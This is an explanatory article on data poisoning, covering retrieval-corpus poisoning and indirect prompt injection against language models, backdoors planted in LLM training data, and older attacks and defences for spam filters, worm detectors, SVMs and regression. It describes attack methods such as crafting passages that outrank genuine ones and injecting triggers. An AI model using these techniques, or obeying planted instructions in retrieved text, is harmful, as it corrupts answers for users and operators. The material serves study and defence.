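# Data poisoning attacks on machine learning, from training data to retrieval

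## How outside data reaches a model, and how poisoning attacks are classified

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data that a machine-learning system learns from or consults, so that the system later behaves as the attacker wishes. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its outputs fit a collection of examples called the training set. A spam filter learns from emails that people have marked as spam or legitimate. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. Anyone who can add an example to the training set can therefore influence the weights. One example among billions normally has a negligible effect, and a poisoning attack tries to increase that effect.

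Developers of language models write very little of their training data themselves. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, uses web-scale text, much of it from crawls, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Common Crawl, a foundation that publishes such archives about once a month, collected 2.2 billion pages for its November 2026 release. Nobody reads that much text before a model trains on it. Fine-tuning then turns the raw model into an assistant. It uses far less data, but of higher quality, such as sample requests with good answers or human judgements of which of two answers is better.

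Ordinary computer security keeps outsiders out with firewalls and passwords, but dataset builders "often invite the outside world in", as Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues put it in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020). An outsider can put corrupted material on the web for a crawler to collect, or send samples directly to a system that learns from its users, such as a chatbot or a spam filter. In both cases the outsider has write access, the ability to get text of their choosing into the data. With a web page this access is uncertain, because crawlers miss pages and developers filter what they collect. A planted text's inclusion probability is the chance that it reaches the final training set.

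Fine-tuning data is harder for attackers to reach than pretraining data, though papers differ on how much harder. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) treats every stage after pretraining as closed to arbitrary web users. But *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that organisations often gather instruction data through crowdsourcing and open-source communities, which outsiders can join. A pretraining attacker needs only a website, while a fine-tuning attacker probably has to sign up as a contributor or get hired.

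### Retrieval-augmented generation

A model's weights stop changing when training ends, so they contain no information about later events. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) works around this by fetching relevant passages for the model when a user asks a question. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis et al. (2020) combined the knowledge stored in a language model's weights with a searchable external index of Wikipedia.

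*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which presents an early attack on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, divides these systems into three parts. The retrieval corpus, which the paper calls the "knowledge database", is a collection of texts such as Wikipedia, news articles or a company's internal documents. The retriever picks out the passages that look most relevant to a question. The language model then receives the question and those passages in its prompt (its input text) and writes an answer.

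The retriever compares texts through embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained encoder computes from a text, in such a way that texts on similar matters get similar lists. If f_Q encodes the question Q and f_T encodes a passage T, the passage's score is

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)),

where Sim is a measure of similarity such as the dot product. Top-k retrieval means taking the k passages with the highest scores.

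Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. Suppose someone asks when the bridge opened in Arden Mills, an invented town, and the question's embedding is (0.8, 0.6). The corpus contains a passage on the history of the bridge at (0.6, 0.8), one on the town's railway at (1, 0) and a soup recipe at (−0.6, 0.8). The dot product multiplies the lists position by position and adds the results. The bridge passage scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, the railway passage 0.80 and the soup recipe 0. With k = 2, the model receives the bridge and railway passages.

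A fourth passage with exactly the same embedding as the question would score 1.00 and rank first, pushing the railway passage out of the results. The score depends only on how close a passage is to the question, regardless of whether the passage is true, so an attacker who can guess the question can use it to make a passage rank higher.

### One false sentence, two routes

Suppose the fourth passage comes from Wikipedia, where a vandal has changed the year the bridge opened from 1913 to 1931. The altered sentence can reach a language model through its training data, which shapes its weights, or through its prompt.

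Wikipedia text reaches a model's weights through a dump, a periodic copy of the whole encyclopedia. Wikipedia forbids crawlers on the live site and offers dumps instead, as Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) explain in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Editors often revert vandalism within minutes, but if the copying process reaches a page before they correct a false year, that dump keeps the error permanently. Dumps used to start on the 1st and the 20th of each month, until a January 2026 decision, recorded in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), ended the mid-month run. A developer then has to download the dump, build a dataset, train a model and release it, which can take many months. By then the false sentence has become a slight change to a great many weights and can't be singled out, and other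 pages with the right year may well outweigh its effect.

Through retrieval, the sentence takes effect the first time a question fetches it, without any training. How soon that can happen depends on how the operator fills the corpus. Wikimedia Enterprise, a data service for Wikipedia content, offers a feed of every change as it happens. A corpus on that feed could pick up the false year almost at once and lose it as soon as an editor reverts the page. The original RAG system used a single Wikipedia dump from December 2018, as *Retro-li* (2024) recounts. A corpus like that would keep the false year until someone replaced the dump, even if an editor had since reverted the page, just as a training set collected before the revert would keep it.

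A successful poison in a model's weights lasts as long as the model does, though more training may weaken it, and it can pass to other models that developers build on top of that one. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a hidden behaviour in a model with 6.9 billion parameters and then trained it further on clean text. The behaviour faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. A poisoned passage in a retrieval corpus does not fade, and *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that it can affect repeated queries across users and sessions. But it can only affect answers to questions that retrieve it.

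The routes differ most in how poison is removed. In a retrieval system, finding the bad passage is the hard part; once the operator deletes it and its embedding, the next answer is free of it. A model's weights contain no passage to delete. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes two kinds of "machine unlearning", both developed for people who want their personal data removed from a model. The exact kind retrains the model without the data, either from scratch or from a saved earlier state. The approximate kind adjusts the existing weights to cancel the data's influence, which takes less computation but gives weaker guarantees. Someone removing poison has the same two options but must also identify which data to unlearn.

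### Evasion and prompt injection

Evasion alters the input at test time, when the finished model is in use, and leaves the training data alone. A spammer evades a filter by misspelling telltale words, and poisons it by getting misleading emails into its training set. Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, give the older names, "causative" for attacks that influence training and "exploratory" for attacks that affect only test data.

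Corpus poisoning, the placing of malicious passages in a retrieval corpus, does not fit neatly into the division between poisoning and evasion. Like evasion, it happens after training, and Zou and colleagues stress that they corrupt neither the language model's training data nor the retriever's. But the attacker resembles a training-data poisoner in changing a store of data that the system uses for everyone, while leaving the user's question unaltered.

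Indirect prompt injection overlaps with corpus poisoning more directly. The attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read while working, such as an email containing a command for an assistant to forward the user's other messages. The attack is possible because language models receive data and instructions through one channel and cannot reliably tell them apart. NIST classifies the poisoning of a RAG corpus as indirect prompt injection because its taxonomy sorts attacks by the capability they need, and both need control over a resource that the system reads while running. Zou and colleagues separate the two because their passages contain false statements rather than instructions and are also built to be retrieved, a step that ordinary prompt injection does not address. "Corpus poisoning" describes where a text is placed and "prompt injection" describes what it contains, so a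 planted passage with an instruction in it is both.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A success rate means little without one, because an attack that works 90 per cent of the time for someone who can read the model's weights may be useless to everyone else. Most poisoning papers use a framework that comes from work on the security of learning systems from 2006 onwards, which Muñoz-González and colleagues extended to classifiers with more than two classes. Two surveys then spread its vocabulary. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018) used the framework as the starting point for a history of attacks on machine learning. Its "wild patterns" are inputs crafted to mislead a model, at training time or at test time. The survey traced research on them to work on spam filters, ten years before the 2014 work on image recognition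 that was commonly believed to have started it. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) covered only poisoning and sorted more than 100 papers by the same scheme.

The attacker's goal has three components: the kind of harm, the choice of victims, and error specificity. An integrity violation lets something malicious through while the system otherwise works normally, an availability violation makes the system useless to its legitimate users, and a privacy violation extracts information. (Cinà and colleagues knew of no poisoning attack of the privacy kind.) The victims can be particular inputs or any input. Error specificity, which Muñoz-González and colleagues added, is whether the attacker wants one particular wrong output or would accept any wrong output. If the correct answer is 1913, a vandal who wants the system to answer "1931" is after a specific error, and one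 who would accept any other wrong answer is after a generic one. Some older papers use "targeted" to mean a specific error, while in the poisoning literature the word refers to the choice of inputs.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the system, to black-box, where the internals are hidden. White-box attacks are often unrealistic, but they show the worst case. An attacker with less knowledge usually collects similar data, trains a surrogate model on it, and prepares the poison against the surrogate, hoping that it transfers to the real model. Biggio and Roli doubt that complete ignorance ever occurs, since anyone attacking an animal classifier knows at least that it was trained on pictures of animals. The meaning of the terms also varies with the system under attack. In *PoisonedRAG*, the white-box attacker knows the retriever's parameters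 but cannot read the corpus or query the language model, which would count as limited knowledge under the 2017 definition.

An attacker's capability is how much of the data they can alter, and under what constraints. The constraints often concern labels, the answers attached to training examples. In a label-flip attack, the attacker changes only the labels, for example by labeling a picture of a stop sign as a speed limit sign. In clean-label poisoning, the labels stay correct, perhaps because experts assign them, and the attacker makes small changes to the examples that a person would overlook.

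### Kinds of poisoning and learning settings

Combinations of these choices give the three standard types of attack. Cinà and colleagues illustrate them with a classifier of street signs.

- Indiscriminate poisoning lowers accuracy in general. The poisoned examples shift the boundary that the model draws between stop signs and speed limits, and it misreads ordinary signs of all sorts.
- Targeted poisoning changes the output for chosen inputs only. The model misreads one particular stop sign and handles the others correctly, so a routine accuracy test shows nothing.
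- Backdoor poisoning plants a hidden behaviour that a trigger activates. If the attacker adds stop signs with a certain sticker to the training set, labelled as speed limits, the model learns to link the sticker with the speed limit. Afterwards any sign with that sticker gets the wrong reading.

The other two types of attack need nothing more from the attacker after training, but a backdoor works only when its trigger appears in the input. Someone has to put it there, unless the attacker picks a trigger that users will supply themselves. For targeted and backdoor attacks, researchers usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of targeted inputs on which the system does what the attacker chose.

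Attacks also depend on who trains the model, and Cinà and colleagues distinguish three settings. In training from scratch, the victim starts from random weights and trains on outside data. In fine-tuning, the victim adapts an existing model with such data. In outsourced training, the victim supplies the data and pays a third party, who is the attacker, to train the model. An outsourcing victim can still test the finished model's accuracy on held-out examples. The usual indiscriminate attack would fail this test because it visibly worsens the model, but a backdoored model can pass with no loss of accuracy. Retrieval fits none of the three settings because the attack requires no training.

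### Poison share and poison count

Papers measure the amount of poison as either a poison share, the fraction of the data that is poisoned, or a poison count, the number of poisoned items. The two can give very different impressions of the same attack. Carlini and colleagues poisoned 1,000 images in a collection of about 400 million. That many images would be laborious to produce by hand, but they made up just 0.00025 per cent of the data. The survey by Cinà and colleagues, which mostly covers attacks on much smaller image datasets, counts anything up to 10 per cent as a small share.

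As a dataset grows, a fixed number of poisoned documents makes up a smaller share of it. Souly and colleagues put 250 poisoned documents, about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), into the training data of language models of several sizes. That was 0.0035 per cent of the tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016 per cent for one with 13 billion, because the larger model trained on far more text. The backdoor worked about equally well in both, so the larger model needed the same number of poisoned documents but a share about twenty times smaller. The share is a good measure for an attacker who controls a fixed fraction of the accounts on a platform, and so can add more poison as the platform grows. The count matters more to an attacker who has to write and host every page.

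In retrieval, the poisoned share of the corpus is a poor measure of an attack's strength. Zou and colleagues injected five texts per question into a corpus of 2,681,468 texts, less than 0.0002 per cent. But the language model receives only the k passages that rank highest, so if k is five and the planted texts take all five places, all the retrieved text is poisoned. The number of poisoned texts should therefore be compared with k. A larger corpus protects the system only if it holds passages that match the question better than the attacker's do.

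## Up to 2010: theory, spam filters and worm detectors

The theory of corrupted training data is older than the attacks. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant defined mathematically what it means to learn a rule from examples, and a year later he allowed for some examples to be wrong. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), worked out how many wrong examples a learner can tolerate. They were thinking of faulty equipment and unreliable teachers rather than attackers, but because such faults are hard to predict, they assumed the worst case, in which an adversary chooses every error.

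### A limit on tolerable corruption

In Valiant's model, a learner receives random positive examples of a rule (spam, say) and random negative ones (legitimate mail). With high probability, it must find a rule whose error rate on new examples of each kind is below a target ε. In Kearns and Li's version, each example has a probability β of falling into the hands of the adversary, who can replace it with anything. The adversary knows the true rule and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. For all but trivial classes of rules, Kearns and Li proved that the learner can succeed only if

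β < ε / (1 + ε).

For a target error rate below 5 per cent, the limit is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8 per cent, of the examples. If the adversary controls that share or more, no algorithm can guarantee the target, however much data it has.

The proof constructs two situations that look identical to the learner. Suppose two rules for spam disagree only about watch adverts and pill adverts. Under rule A, watch adverts are spam and pill adverts are legitimate; under rule B it is the other way round. Whichever kind is spam makes up 5 per cent of all genuine spam. The learner gets 2,100 examples of spam, and the adversary controls 100 of them. If rule A is true, the 2,000 genuine examples include 100 watch adverts, and the adversary adds 100 pill adverts. If rule B is true, they include 100 pill adverts, and the adversary adds 100 watch adverts. Either way, the learner gets 100 of each. The adversary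 does the same to the legitimate mail, so that doesn't distinguish the rules either. The learner can only guess which rule is true, and if it guesses wrong it misclassifies 5 per cent of spam. More data would not help, because the proportions would stay the same.

This is a worst case, because the proof uses rules and data chosen to suit the adversary. Kearns and Li also showed that a learner can reach its target when β is below ε/4 by searching for the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples, though the search may take impractically long. Random mistakes do much less harm. Kearns and Li cite an earlier result that some learners can cope with error rates approaching 50 per cent if labels flip at random.

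A learner also needs many more examples as the corruption rate approaches the limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that when the rate is Δ below the limit, the learner needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where d measures the complexity of the class of rules. Halving the distance to the limit quadruples the first term. Theorists still study this model. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares it with one in which the adversary also chooses which examples to corrupt.

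### Worm signatures

A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by exploiting a flaw in their software. Filters can block a worm if they have its signature, a pattern of bytes that appears in its traffic, but people write signatures too slowly to stop a fast worm. From about 2003, researchers built systems that generated signatures automatically. One of these systems, Polygraph (2005), targeted polymorphic worms, which scramble most of their content in every copy but can't change the few bytes that exploit the flaw. Polygraph compared a pool of suspicious traffic with a pool of innocent traffic to find those bytes.

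In *Paragraph* (2006), Newsome, Karp and Song attacked Polygraph, the worm detector they had developed a year earlier. They started with its simplest kind of signature, which consists of all the byte strings that every suspicious sample has in common. The worm's author adds unnecessary strings to every copy, and Polygraph includes them in the signature. Later copies get past the filter by leaving one of them out. Once Polygraph has collected some of these copies and corrected the signature, the author drops another string. With 400 unnecessary strings, the signature stays useless until Polygraph has seen 400 samples.

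Newsome and colleagues modelled a worm spreading among a million vulnerable computers. An ordinary polymorphic worm infected 0.5 per cent of them before Polygraph stopped it, and a worm with the unnecessary strings infected 33 per cent. The model favoured the defender by assuming that every new signature reached all filters instantly. All the samples in the attack were real worms with the correct label, so the attack was an early case of what researchers now call clean-label poisoning.

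Polygraph could also weight each string by how often it occurred in the two pools, and signatures built this way resisted the trick. Newsome and colleagues attacked these signatures with strings that occur together in a small share of innocent traffic, which forced Polygraph to either block that traffic or let the worm through. They thought the same attack could work on spam filters. For instance, a spammer might borrow the vocabulary of job offers so that a filter trained on the spam would block real offers.

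Polygraph's developers had reported that it still worked when 80 per cent of the suspicious traffic was unrelated to the worm. Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (2006), showed that it tolerated much less if the noise was deliberate. Their worm sent a decoy along with each real copy. The decoy resembled the copy but lacked the bytes that exploit the flaw, so a system that flagged one would probably flag both. With one decoy per copy, or 50 per cent noise, all three of Polygraph's signature types failed together in 44 per cent of trials in one experiment and 20 per cent in another. With two decoys per copy, the figures were 62 and 85 per cent. (Polygraph's code was not public, so these tests used a reimplementation.)

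Newsome and colleagues replied that better sample collection would keep decoys out, for example by running the vulnerable software and checking whether the traffic exploits it. Their own attack would survive that check because its samples do exploit the software. In *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation* (2008), Venkataraman, Blum and Song derived lower bounds on how long any system that extracts patterns in this way takes to reach a correct signature when an adversary interferes.

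### How SpamBayes scores words

The most detailed early study of poisoning concerned SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter with over 700,000 downloads. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues imagined an organisation that trains one filter on everybody's incoming mail and retrains it regularly, perhaps every week. An attacker can add to the training data just by sending the organisation email. Careful labelling doesn't prevent the attack, because the attack emails really are spam and an honest person will give them the label the attacker wants. Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls the body of an email but not its headers, and can never get an attack email labelled as legitimate.

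SpamBayes gives every word a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail, or "ham") and 1 (typical of spam). The raw score of a word w is

P(w) = p_spam(w) / (p_spam(w) + p_ham(w)),

where p_spam(w) is the share of the spam emails in the training set that contain the word, and p_ham(w) is the share of the ham emails that do. A few chance occurrences could make this score extreme, so SpamBayes pulls it towards a default value x:

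f(w) = (s·x + N(w)·P(w)) / (s + N(w)).

N(w) is the number of training emails that contain the word, and s sets the strength of the pull.

For example, if a training set has 500 spam and 500 ham emails, and the word "scaffolding" occurs in five ham emails and no spam, its raw score is 0. With x = 0.5 and s = 1, its final score is 0.5/6, or 0.08. Suppose an attacker then sends ten emails containing the word, about 1 per cent of the training set, and the filter trains on them as spam. The word now occurs in 10 of 510 spam emails, or 1.96 per cent, and still in 1 per cent of ham. Its raw score rises to 1.96 / (1.96 + 1) = 0.66, and its final score to 0.65. The scores of common words are much harder to change. If "meeting" occurs in 200 ham and 50 spam emails, ten such emails containing it raise its raw score only from 0.20 to 0.23.

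SpamBayes scores a whole message by taking up to 150 of its most informative words, ignoring those with scores between 0.4 and 0.6, and combining their scores with a statistical test. By default, a message that scores up to 0.15 counts as ham, one above 0.9 as spam, and anything in between as "unsure". For a message scored on only two words, both with the counts of "scaffolding", the ten attack emails would raise the score from 0.03 to 0.71, from ham to unsure. An unsure verdict is nearly as bad for the user as a spam verdict, because some email programs move unsure messages out of the inbox, and if the messages stay in the inbox, the filter saves the user little work.

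### The dictionary attack and the focused attack

Word scores don't affect each other directly, and raising a word's score never lowers a message's score. The attacker therefore does best by including every word that might occur in the emails they want blocked. The number of words needed depends on what the attacker knows.

In the dictionary attack, the attacker knows only which language the victim uses, and fills each email with a whole dictionary. The attacker wants the filter to block so much legitimate mail that the user turns it off and sees the spam again. Nelson and colleagues tried an English dictionary of 98,568 words and a list of the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussion groups. They trained SpamBayes on 10,000 emails, half of them spam, from a public collection based on the mail of the energy company Enron. With 101 attack emails, 1 per cent of the training set, the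 Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36 per cent of legitimate emails. The dictionary version did less damage because dictionaries lack the slang and common misspellings found in emails.

The attack was larger than a poison share of 1 per cent suggests. When the attack emails were 2 per cent of the messages, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, or about 86 per cent of the text. Much of the damage was due to SpamBayes counting how many emails contain each word, regardless of their length, which lets one enormous email shift tens of thousands of scores at once. In the 1 per cent attack, the attacker controlled 2 per cent of the spam examples, and for that share Kearns and Li's limit only rules out guaranteeing an error rate of about 2 per cent or lower.

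The focused attack is meant to stop one particular email. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to keep a competitor's bid from reaching a client, and sends the client spam containing the names of the competitor's company, products and staff. They tested the attack on 20 legitimate emails, with an inbox of 5,000 messages and 300 attack emails (6 per cent). When the attacker guessed 30 per cent of the words in the target email, the filter's classification changed for 60 per cent of the targets. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified 32 per cent of them. Partial guesses work because the scores of the guessed words rise sharply, while those of the other words fall only slightly.

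All of these experiments used archived mail, years before reports of real attempts to poison commercial filters.

### Rejecting harmful training messages

Nelson and colleagues also proposed a defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which tests each email before the filter trains on it. RONI draws 20 emails at random as a training set, small enough for a single bad email to have a large effect, and another 50 as a test set. It trains one filter on the 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the email being tested, then compares their accuracy on the 50. It does this five times with different samples and rejects the email if adding it lowers accuracy too much on average.

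In a preliminary test, RONI caught every dictionary email and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Adding a dictionary email to the training set reduced the number of ham messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while adding an ordinary spam message reduced it by at most 4.4, so a threshold between those figures separated the two types. But RONI could not tell focused attack emails from ordinary spam, because focused attacks target one future email, which isn't in the test set, and may leave accuracy on everything else unchanged.

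A second defence readjusted the thresholds for ham and spam after each round of training, on the theory that the dictionary attack raises all scores without changing their order. It kept ham out of the spam category, but the filter then labelled almost all spam as unsure, even when attack emails made up only 1 per cent of the inbox.

### A taxonomy of attacks

The same research group had already published a general classification of attacks in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), which used a network intrusion detector as its example and sorted attacks along three axes. The first axis separates causative attacks, which influence training, from exploratory ones. The second is a continuous range from targeted to indiscriminate attacks, and the third separates attacks on integrity from attacks on availability. In the 2006 version, an availability attack causes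 so many errors, both missed intrusions and false alarms, that the system becomes unusable.

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) shifted the last definition towards blocking legitimate inputs, so it also covers a focused attack on a single email. The three axes give eight classes of attack, shown here for a spam filter.

| | Integrity: spam gets through | Availability: legitimate mail is lost |
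|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Train the filter to accept one planned spam message | Focused attack |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Train the filter to accept any one of many variants | Dictionary attack |
| Exploratory, targeted | Reword a chosen spam message until it passes | Bury one person's inbox in replies to spam sent in their name |
| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Look for any spam message that passes | Do the same to any of several inboxes |

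The attack in which a worm carries unnecessary strings is a causative integrity attack, because it gets worms past the filter. Kearns and Li's result applies to all four causative classes, since their adversary can corrupt examples for any purpose.

Barreno and colleagues also pointed out in 2006 that continuous training makes causative attacks easier. A system that keeps learning can adapt to new kinds of intrusion, but an attacker can also shift the system's behaviour in small steps that are hard to notice. Their three axes leave out the attacker's knowledge, which is the main difference between the dictionary attack and the focused attack. The later framework of goal, knowledge and capability made it a separate dimension.

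## 2012 to 2018: calculating the most damaging training points

The early attacks on spam filters and worm detectors depended on knowing one system well enough to see what would mislead it. From 2012, researchers worked on a general method that takes a learning algorithm and its training data and calculates which extra training points would do the most damage. They used it mainly for indiscriminate poisoning and usually assumed that the attacker knew almost everything about the victim.

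### One optimisation inside another

Training searches for the parameters that minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly a model fits its training data. The attacker wants the finished model to have a high loss on clean data, but can influence it only by adding training points. In symbols, the attacker's problem is

maximise W(D_val, θ*) over the choice of D_p,
where θ* is the θ that minimises L(D_tr ∪ D_p, θ).

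D_tr is the clean training data, D_p the poison, and θ the model's parameters. L is the loss that the victim minimises. W is the loss of the finished model on D_val, a set of clean examples that the attacker keeps for measuring the damage. This is a bilevel problem, because the victim's optimisation sits inside the attacker's. (The later attack on retrieval in *PoisonedRAG* is an optimisation problem too, but it has no training step inside it.)

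Linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose the clean data are five points, (0,0), (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and (4,4). The best line is y = x, which fits them with no error. The attacker may add one point, with both coordinates between 0 and 4. The usual measure of damage is the mean squared error, the average of the squared vertical distances between the new line and the clean points. A poisoned point at (2,0) lowers the whole line by 0.33 and produces an error of 0.11. A point at (3,0) also tilts the line, and the error is 0.32. With a point at (4,0), the line becomes y = 0.5 + 0.5x, and the error is 0.75.

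The attacker therefore gains by moving the point to the right. With hundreds of features instead of one, the attacker cannot try every position and must calculate which direction raises the error fastest. That direction is the gradient of W with respect to the poisoned point. It is hard to calculate because the point affects W only through the victim's training.

### A gradient for support vector machines

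Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, calculated this gradient for the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary and tries to leave a wide margin on either side. The best boundary satisfies a set of equations called the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. These divide the training points into three groups: points beyond the margin, which have no influence on the boundary; points exactly on the margin's edge; and points inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. If the poisoned point moves a tiny distance and no point changes group, the boundary has to shift so that the equations still hold. Solving for that shift shows how the victim's model would change, without retraining it.

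Later papers use a version that covers any model with a smooth, convex loss, meaning roughly a bowl-shaped one. For a poisoned point x,

∇ₓW = −(∇ₓ∇_θL) (∇²_θL)⁻¹ (∇_θW).

The first factor measures how moving the point changes its contribution to the training gradient. The second, the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives called the Hessian, determines how much the parameters shift in response. The third measures how a change in the parameters affects the loss on the attacker's clean examples.

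The attack copies a training example and gives the copy the wrong label. It then moves the copy a small step along the gradient, updates the SVM, and repeats until the loss stops rising. It can stop at a point that is more damaging than those nearby but not the most damaging overall. Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, using 100 training images. In the runs they show, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent, far more than a mislabelled image did without optimisation. The optimised images came to look more like the digits named by their false labels. For instance, the bottom of a 7 labelled as a 1 became straighter.

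One poisoned image in 101 is about 1 per cent of the training set, but every image has a lot of influence in a set that small. The results also varied considerably between runs.

### Extending the method to neural networks

The KKT method is poorly suited to neural networks. It requires inverting the Hessian, which has a row and a column for every parameter, and the time this takes grows with the cube of the number of parameters. The method's equations also hold only at the exact minimum of the training loss, and developers often stop training a network before it reaches that point.

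Muñoz-González and colleagues replaced the equations with the training process itself. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, changes the parameters in steps,

θ_(t+1) = θ_t − η ∇_θL(θ_t),

where η sets the size of the step. The final parameters are the result of many such steps, so the chain rule of calculus can trace a poisoned point's influence back through them one at a time. Storing the parameters from every step would take too much memory. Back-gradient optimisation, a technique from work on tuning learning algorithms, avoids this by running the updates in reverse and recovering the earlier parameters along the way. It also works with incomplete training, which in these experiments meant between 60 and 200 steps.

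When poison made up 15 per cent of a training set with 100 clean emails, the error rate of two linear spam classifiers rose to as much as 30 per cent, and that of a network with ten hidden units to 25 per cent. The attack could also be used to cause a particular mistake. When Muñoz-González and colleagues tried to make a linear digit classifier read 8s as 3s, a poison share of less than 4 per cent raised its error on 8s from about 20 to 50 per cent and barely affected its error on most other digits.

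Adding ten poisoned images to 1,000 clean ones made no significant difference to a larger network, a convolutional one (a design for recognising images) with more than 450,000 parameters. Under the same conditions, the error of a linear classifier rose from 2 to 4.3 per cent. The attack could now be run end to end on a deep network, but this small test gave no evidence that poisoning 1 per cent of the training data would do such a network much harm.

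### Attacks on linear regression

*Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) was the first systematic study of poisoning against linear regression, which predicts a number, the response, as a weighted sum of features plus a constant. The victim minimises the mean squared error, in most versions with an added penalty on large weights. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the weights and LASSO their absolute values. Jagielski and colleagues scaled all features and responses to lie between 0 and 1, and let the attacker add points anywhere in that range.

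They began with a baseline adapted from an earlier attack on classifiers. It copies random training points, replaces each response y with 1 − y, and then moves only the features along the gradient. They tried three changes:

- starting each response at 0 or 1, whichever is further from the original value;
- moving the response as well as the features, which is possible because a response can take any value in the range, unlike a class label;
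- measuring the damage on separate clean data instead of on the victim's training data.

For LASSO on house prices, with a poison share of 20 per cent, the baseline attack produced a mean squared error of 0.054. The first change alone raised this to 0.172, and the other two together raised it to 0.369. On loan data, the best combination raised the error only from the baseline's 0.027 to 0.038. A straight line fitted the loans poorly to begin with, which may have limited how far the poison could differ from the genuine data. The paper's main attack, OptP, is whichever combination did best for a given model and dataset, so a real attacker would have to try several.

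A second attack, StatP, needs much less information, because the attacker doesn't have to know the regression method or the individual training records. The attacker estimates the mean and covariance of the training data (the average of each feature, and how the features vary together) and draws random points from a bell-shaped distribution with the same statistics. Each feature is then rounded to 0 or 1, because the most effective poison tends to lie in the corners of the permitted range, as (4,0) does in the example above. The attacker then queries the model at each point and sets the response to 0 or 1, whichever is further from the prediction. StatP took at most about a tenth of a second to produce its points, while OptP took several minutes on the house data. StatP was usually somewhat weaker, though it matched OptP in two cases and beat it by 11 per cent in a third.

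The experiments used three public datasets.

| Data | Number to predict | Full size | Features after processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | Dose of warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting | 5,700 patients | 167 |
| Loans | Interest rate | 887,383 loans | 89 |
| House prices | Sale price | 1,460 houses | 275 |

Jagielski and colleagues took 1,400 records from each dataset and used a third of them for training. They varied the share of poisoned points from 4 to 20 per cent. In the worst case, the OptP attack made the mean squared error 155.7 times as large as that of the clean model.

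To show the practical effect of such errors, the researchers compared the warfarin doses that the model recommended before and after poisoning. With LASSO and a poison share of 20 per cent, the dose changed by at least 93 per cent for three quarters of the patients, 139 per cent for half, and 359 per cent for a tenth. With a poison share of 8 per cent, half of the doses still changed by at least 75 per cent. No patient received these doses, and a doctor would probably question many of them. A model this inaccurate would also fail an accuracy test if the hospital had trusted records to test it on.

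### The TRIM defence

Jagielski and colleagues also proposed a defence, TRIM, which relies on poisoned points having to lie far from the correct line to do much damage. For a training set of N points, n of them clean, TRIM works as follows.

1. Pick n points at random and fit a model to them.
2. Calculate the residual of all N points, which is the distance between each actual response and the model's prediction.
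3. Keep the n points with the smallest residuals and fit the model again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops falling.

In the example with the poisoned point at (4,0), the line fitted to all six points is y = 0.5 + 0.5x. The poisoned point has the largest residual, 2.5, and the largest residual among the clean points is 1.5, at (4,4). Dropping the point with the largest residual therefore removes the poisoned point and restores the slope to 1.

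TRIM starts from five random points rather than all six. Five of the six possible starts also lead to the correct line, but the start that leaves out (4,4) gives a line with a slope of 0.2. The residual from that line is 2.4 for (4,4) and 1.6 for the poison point, so TRIM leaves out (4,4) again and stops. Running TRIM several times and keeping the result with the lowest loss would solve the problem here.

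TRIM's theoretical guarantee also applies only if TRIM finds the best possible choice of training points, which it may not do. Let n be the number of clean points and α the number of poisoned points divided by n. Jagielski and colleagues proved that a model trained on the best possible choice of n points fits at least (1 − α)n of the clean points well. For regression without a penalty, its mean squared error on those points is at most 1/(1 − α) times the error of a model trained on clean data. With one poisoned point for every five clean ones, that factor is 1.25.

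In the experiments TRIM did much better than its guarantee. Its error stayed within 1 per cent of the clean model's for both ridge and LASSO, and it took 0.02 seconds on the house data. Older methods from robust statistics failed because they were designed for random outliers, while the poison resembled genuine data. One of them, Huber regression, made the error of a poisoned ridge model more than three times worse. RONI, the defence that tests each training email for its effect on a spam filter, did not help either, because no single poisoned point had a large enough effect to stand out.

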